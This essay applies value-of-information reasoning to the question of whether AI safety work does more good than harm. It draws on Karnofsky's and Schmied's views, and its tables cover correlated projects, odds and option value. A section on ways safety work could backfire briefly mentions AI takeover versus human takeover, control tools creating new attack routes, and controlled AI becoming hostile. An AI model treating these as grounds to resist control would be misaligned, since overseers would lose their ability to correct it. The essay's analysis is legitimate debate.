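A developer could get a closer match by training one of its own large models on the text near the end of pretraining, running its usual post-training, and testing the model on long tasks. If that raised the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3, a developer with a mean of $10 million could pay up to $2.3 million for the test, while repeating the small experiment would not be worth $200,000.

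## AI safety work as a whole: even odds and little evidence to be had

Information seems like it should be worth most for AI safety work as a whole, because the possible effects are enormous and some people who know the field well put the odds of doing good close to even. But nobody can run an experiment on the whole field, as a developer can when it spends a few hundred thousand dollars to test whether to add stories about well-behaved AI to its training data.

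### How close to even the odds are

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. In a July 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin asked him whether people could be 60 per cent confident that their safety project would do good, or only 51 per cent. Karnofsky tended to think the odds were worse than 51/49. He said people overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and that the more they learn about considerations they had missed, the closer the odds will get to "50+ε%", where ε is very small. He still considers AI safety a great cause to work in.

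He was talking about one person's project, judged by its effect on the future over billions of years. Wiblin thought the odds were more like 60/40 for work on alignment or security over the next 20 to 50 years, and Karnofsky agreed that such odds become more reasonable as the scope narrows. Karnofsky also thought that doing far more of everything would probably have better odds than 51/49, because some errors would cancel out.

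The size of the improvement depends on whether projects tend to go wrong together. The table assumes that every project has a 51 per cent chance of doing good and that the projects' effects are normally distributed with the same mean and spread.

| Number of projects | Chance of doing good in total, independent effects | With a correlation of 0.01 | With a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 51% |
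| 100 | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 60% | 53% |

If the effects of 10,000 barely promising projects are independent, the projects are almost certain to do good in total. If the effects of every two projects have a correlation of 0.1, the chance never gets much above 53 per cent, however many projects there are. Some of the risks that worry Karnofsky would affect most projects in the same way, such as the possibility that keeping humans in control of AI is itself a mistake. Someone can therefore consistently be almost undecided about each project and confident about the field, but only if they think the main risks differ from project to project.

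In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) puts the chance that AI safety work has done good so far at "maybe 60%", with "very low credal resilience", meaning he could easily change his mind. A commenter on *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* thought it unclear whether past efforts on AI risk, other than field-building, had done more good than harm.

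A grant investigator at Open Philanthropy reported a similar experience in a comment on Zhang's *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* (2021). Whenever they examined the case for funding an AI-related intervention to improve the long-term future, they concluded that it was nearly as likely to do harm as good. They ended up funding almost nothing except work that created knowledge or trained people. The investigator seems to have worked mostly on AI governance (laws, policies and institutions), and the odds may be better for technical research.

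### How safety work might do harm

Schmied's list covers more than the cases discussed so far. Most of the possible harms on it work in one of these ways:

- Safety work may speed up AI. Research can make models more capable, and training programmes, funding and publicity can bring in people and money. Critics once said this mainly about RLHF, and now also say it about interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and about tests of what models can do. The charge that the safety movement helped to found the leading laboratories also belongs here.
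- It may give false assurance. Weak or misleading research can help a company look responsible and convince people that a problem is closer to a solution than it is. Karnofsky adds that an exciting method that fails may displace one that would have worked.
- It may lead to bad policy or conflict. Regulation can make things worse, rivalry between great powers can increase, and activists can turn people against the cause.
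- It may leave the wrong party in control. Keeping AI systems obedient makes a takeover by AI less likely relative to a takeover by a group of people, which might be worse. If AI systems can themselves suffer, controlling them may harm them. It may also make them hostile.
- It may damage the field itself, if people in it become less honest or think less clearly as it grows and joins the mainstream.

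Readers suggested other ways safety work could do harm. One thought that warnings about AI might drive somebody to violence, and another that safety work might delay the benefits of AI. A reader of *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* on LessWrong pointed out that security software often gives attackers a new way into a system, and that tools for controlling AI could do the same. Schmied deliberately left out the worry about stories of evil AI in training data because he expects later training to outweigh their effect.

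The list gives no probabilities or sizes, so a funder can't use it to work out whether the mean is positive or negative. But it helps explain why Karnofsky expects the odds to stay near even. Concentrating AI in a few hands makes authoritarian rule more likely, while spreading it widely makes misuse more likely, and almost any policy moves the world toward one or the other. Karnofsky thinks even technical research affects policy, because governments will respond to how solvable the problems look.

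### How much of the answer anyone can get

Suppose the field's net benefit has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, in arbitrary units. The EVPI is then 39.9 units. If the whole future of humanity is at stake, each unit could be worth a great deal, so it seems funders should spend heavily on finding out whether the field does more good than harm.

But nobody can supply the answer that is worth 39.9. Karnofsky expects more learning to bring the odds closer to 50 per cent. Someone who can predict which way their odds will move should move them immediately, which leaves only the prediction that the odds will start near even and stay there. If they stay between 49 and 51 per cent, and beliefs remain normally distributed, the estimate of X stays within 2.5 of zero. Evidence that moves the estimate so little is worth at most 1.25 to a funder whose estimate starts at zero.

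A slightly more hopeful assumption is that all the evidence anyone could collect has a correlation of 0.05 with X. That evidence would typically move the probability from 50 per cent to about 48 or 52 per cent. The table shows what it would be worth, with the same spread of 100.

| Chance of doing good | Mean | EVPI | Value of the obtainable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 39.9 | 2.0 |
| 51% | 2.5 | 38.7 | 1.0 |
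| 52% | 5 | 37.4 | 0.42 |
| 54% | 10 | 35.1 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 25 | 28.6 | almost 0 |

When a funder's confidence rises from 50 to 54 per cent, the EVPI falls by only an eighth, but the evidence loses nearly all its value. Evidence this weak is worth much only to a funder who is almost exactly undecided.

Schmied's remark about low resilience therefore matters more than his 60 per cent figure. If he means that obtainable evidence could have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, that evidence would be worth 9.9 to him, even with a mean of 25. With a correlation of 0.05, it would be worth almost nothing. People who want more research on whether the field as a whole helps or harms need to argue that the research would be informative, and high stakes are not evidence that it would be.

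When the stakes are larger, the correlation may even be lower. Suppose a project's effects over the next 30 years have a mean of +2.5 and a standard deviation of 10, which gives it a 60 per cent chance of doing good. A study with a correlation of 0.5 with those effects is worth 1.0, and the EVPI is 2.9. Now add effects on the far future with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, independent of the earlier effects and impossible to study. The chance of doing good drops to 51 per cent and the EVPI rises to 39, but the study is still worth 1.0. It would be worth more only if the effects over the next 30 years helped predict those in the far future.

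Information worth 1 or 2 units can still be worth paying for. If a unit is worth $10 million and a study costs $1 million, an undecided funder should fund the study.

### Even odds and unequal stakes

The expected value can also be far from zero when the odds are near even. In the earlier example of a grant that could yield +10 or −90, even odds give an expected value of −40, so a funder could easily decide to turn it down.

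The possible outcomes of safety work may be just as lopsided. Karnofsky mentioned that a human who took over the world might be more likely than an AI to inflict suffering deliberately. Someone who considers such suffering far worse than human extinction, and thinks safety work makes it more likely, could have a very negative mean at 51/49 odds. Someone else with the same odds could have a very positive mean, because they think most of the harms amount to a few months' lost time while the main benefit is the survival of humanity. Neither is undecided, so weak evidence about the odds would be worth little to either.

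Studying the sizes of the effects can therefore be more useful than studying the odds. Suppose a programme will do good or harm with even odds, and a funder thinks it equally likely that the sizes are +150 and −50, or +50 and −150. The mean effect is zero. A study that reveals which pair is right leaves the chance of harm at 50 per cent but moves the mean to +50 or −50. The funder then supports the programme only in the first case, so the study is worth 25, half of the EVPI. Karnofsky's prediction is about the odds, so it doesn't rule out learning about the sizes.

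Wiblin also thought it overwhelmingly likely that any one piece of safety work makes no difference. His 60/40 odds applied to the cases where it does. Like replaceability, a small chance of mattering lowers the value of information without changing those odds. A project with a 1 per cent chance of mattering has a hundredth of the EVPI it would have if it were certain to matter.

Uncertainty about whether AI safety work helps or harms also affects how it compares with other causes. If the work has a 51 per cent chance of doing good and a 49 per cent chance of doing equally large harm, its mean effect is 2 per cent of that size, so the effect has to be 50 times as large as a certain benefit elsewhere to match it in expected value. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that this uncertainty is one reason he doesn't think AI work beats every other cause by orders of magnitude. He suggested that people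 who want a smaller but more reliable effect consider global poverty or farm animal welfare. For a funder who also supports those causes, the indifference point is the funding bar rather than zero, so a mean of zero is a clear reason to spend the money elsewhere.

### Choices that someone faces

Funders decide on grants, researchers on jobs and governments on laws, but nobody decides whether AI safety work as a whole should exist. Learning whether the field does more good than harm helps these people only as far as their own option resembles the rest of the field. If a grant's net benefit has a mean of zero, a standard deviation of 100 and a correlation of 0.1 with the field's net benefit, knowing for certain whether the field does more good than harm is worth 4.0 to the funder. Evidence that has a correlation of 0.05 with the field's net benefit is worth 0.2.

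Narrower questions may have better answers. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how safety work can backfire, includes Wei Dai's argument that the value of safety research depends on how obvious the problem is. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to release an AI system while a safety problem they understand remains unsolved. Solving such a problem therefore brings the release forward, which leaves less time to work on problems they don't understand and would ignore. On this view, work on the obvious problems has little value or does harm.

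This argument depends on leaders holding a system back until the obvious problem is solved. If they would release it anyway, solving the problem makes the system safer without bringing the release forward. A funder can investigate whether a particular problem would delay a particular company by looking at which faults have delayed releases before. The answer could change a grant this year, unlike a verdict on the whole field.

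Other narrow questions are almost as hard as the broad one. In another conversation in the collection, Wiblin said that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 0.1 to 50 per cent. Suppose that limiting advanced AI to a few companies would halve that chance but add 5 percentage points to the chance that a small group seizes power, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The policy would then lower the total risk by 20 percentage points if the chance of losing control is 50 per cent, but raise it by about 5 points if that chance is 0.1 per cent.

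People who are sure of either figure have no use for a study. Someone who gives the higher figure a 20% chance of being right and the lower figure 80% is almost exactly undecided. Learning which is right would let them reduce the risk by 4 percentage points on average. But Wiblin also said that discussion has brought people's views only a little closer together, so they may be able to get only a small part of that reduction.

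### Beliefs too vague for a single number

All these calculations assume that the funder has a mean estimate of the intervention's effect. Anthony DiGiovanni, who compiled *Quotes*, doubts that anyone can weigh the good and bad effects precisely enough to call an intervention positive or negative in expectation "without making an arbitrary call". In the discussion of Schmied's list, he added that the effects people have thought of are a tiny and biased sample of those that matter, so a favourable balance among them is weak evidence about the total.

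Schmied thought people know more than that and can make reasonable guesses. But when a reader asked whether he expected new items on the list, he was unsure. People had known about every item for several years, which suggests that new ones are rare, but there are so many possible considerations that he doubted the list was complete.

If DiGiovanni is right, a funder's beliefs may support a range of means for a grant's value, say from −20 to +30, with no reason to prefer any point in it. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent funder, with a mean of exactly zero, would make the grant if somebody improved it by 1 unit. The same improvement would only shift the range to −19 to +31, and the funder would still have no answer.

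For this second funder, "near zero" has no clear meaning, and the point of indifference, where information is worth most, becomes a region in which neither option is better. The formulas still apply to each mean in the range. With a standard deviation of 100, perfect information is worth between 26.7 and 39.9, so paying 20 for it is worthwhile at every mean in the range. Evidence with a correlation of 0.05 is worth between almost nothing and 2.0, so the funder can reject it at a price of 3 but has no clear answer at a price of 1.

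Even weak evidence settles the choice for an indifferent funder, but not for a funder with the range of means. If a result moves every mean by 5, the range becomes −15 to +35 or −25 to +25, and both still include zero. Only strong evidence could move the whole range above or below zero. The ceiling on the value of information, half the standard deviation, also still holds if the funder uses the largest standard deviation they consider reasonable.

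Someone with vague beliefs still has to choose, because turning down a grant also has unknown effects. They might decide on other grounds, such as Karnofsky's advice to give a lot of weight to where they would be happy working.

### Whether to carry on in the meantime

Some argue for continuing safety research, despite doubts about whether it helps or harms, because a research programme is much easier to stop than to start. Continuing would then preserve option value, the value of being able to choose later. Others reply that stopping is often harder than starting, since a programme can be very hard to end once people earn their living from it, especially if only specialists can judge whether it works.

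In a simple model, the value of a ten-year programme has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, and accrues evenly over the years. Evidence about that value arrives after the first year. If the evidence is bad, the funder tries to stop the programme but may not succeed. The table gives the expected value of starting now.

| Chance that the funder can stop | Value with perfect information | Value with a correlation of 0.05 |
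|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35.9 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 0.18 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the programme continues whatever the evidence shows, so even perfect and free information is worth nothing for this decision.

If the funder instead waits a year and then tries to start if the evidence is good, the same figures apply, except that the chance of being able to start replaces the chance of being able to stop. An undecided funder should therefore carry on if stopping is easier than starting, and wait if it is harder. The two sides agree on this logic but disagree about which is easier, and the answer probably varies by programme.

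There is a limit to how much this dispute can matter, because option value comes entirely from what the funder will learn in time to act on it. If Karnofsky is right that the odds will stay near even, keeping the option open is worth at most about 2 units in this example (last column), whichever side is right about stopping.

Karnofsky distrusts the idea of option value in policy for another reason. If a funder helps give a government new powers over AI, whoever is in power later will decide whether to use them, and nobody knows who that will be or what they will want. He therefore doesn't regard giving the government that option as neutral. The rule that free information and extra options can't hurt doesn't apply when someone with different aims will make the choice.

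If a funder does expect to learn something, making programmes easier to end is worthwhile, for example through fixed terms and an outside reviewer who doesn't depend on the grant. In the model, raising the chance of being able to end a programme from 10 to 50 per cent adds 14.4 units if the evidence will be perfect, and 0.7 if it will be as weak as Karnofsky's view suggests.
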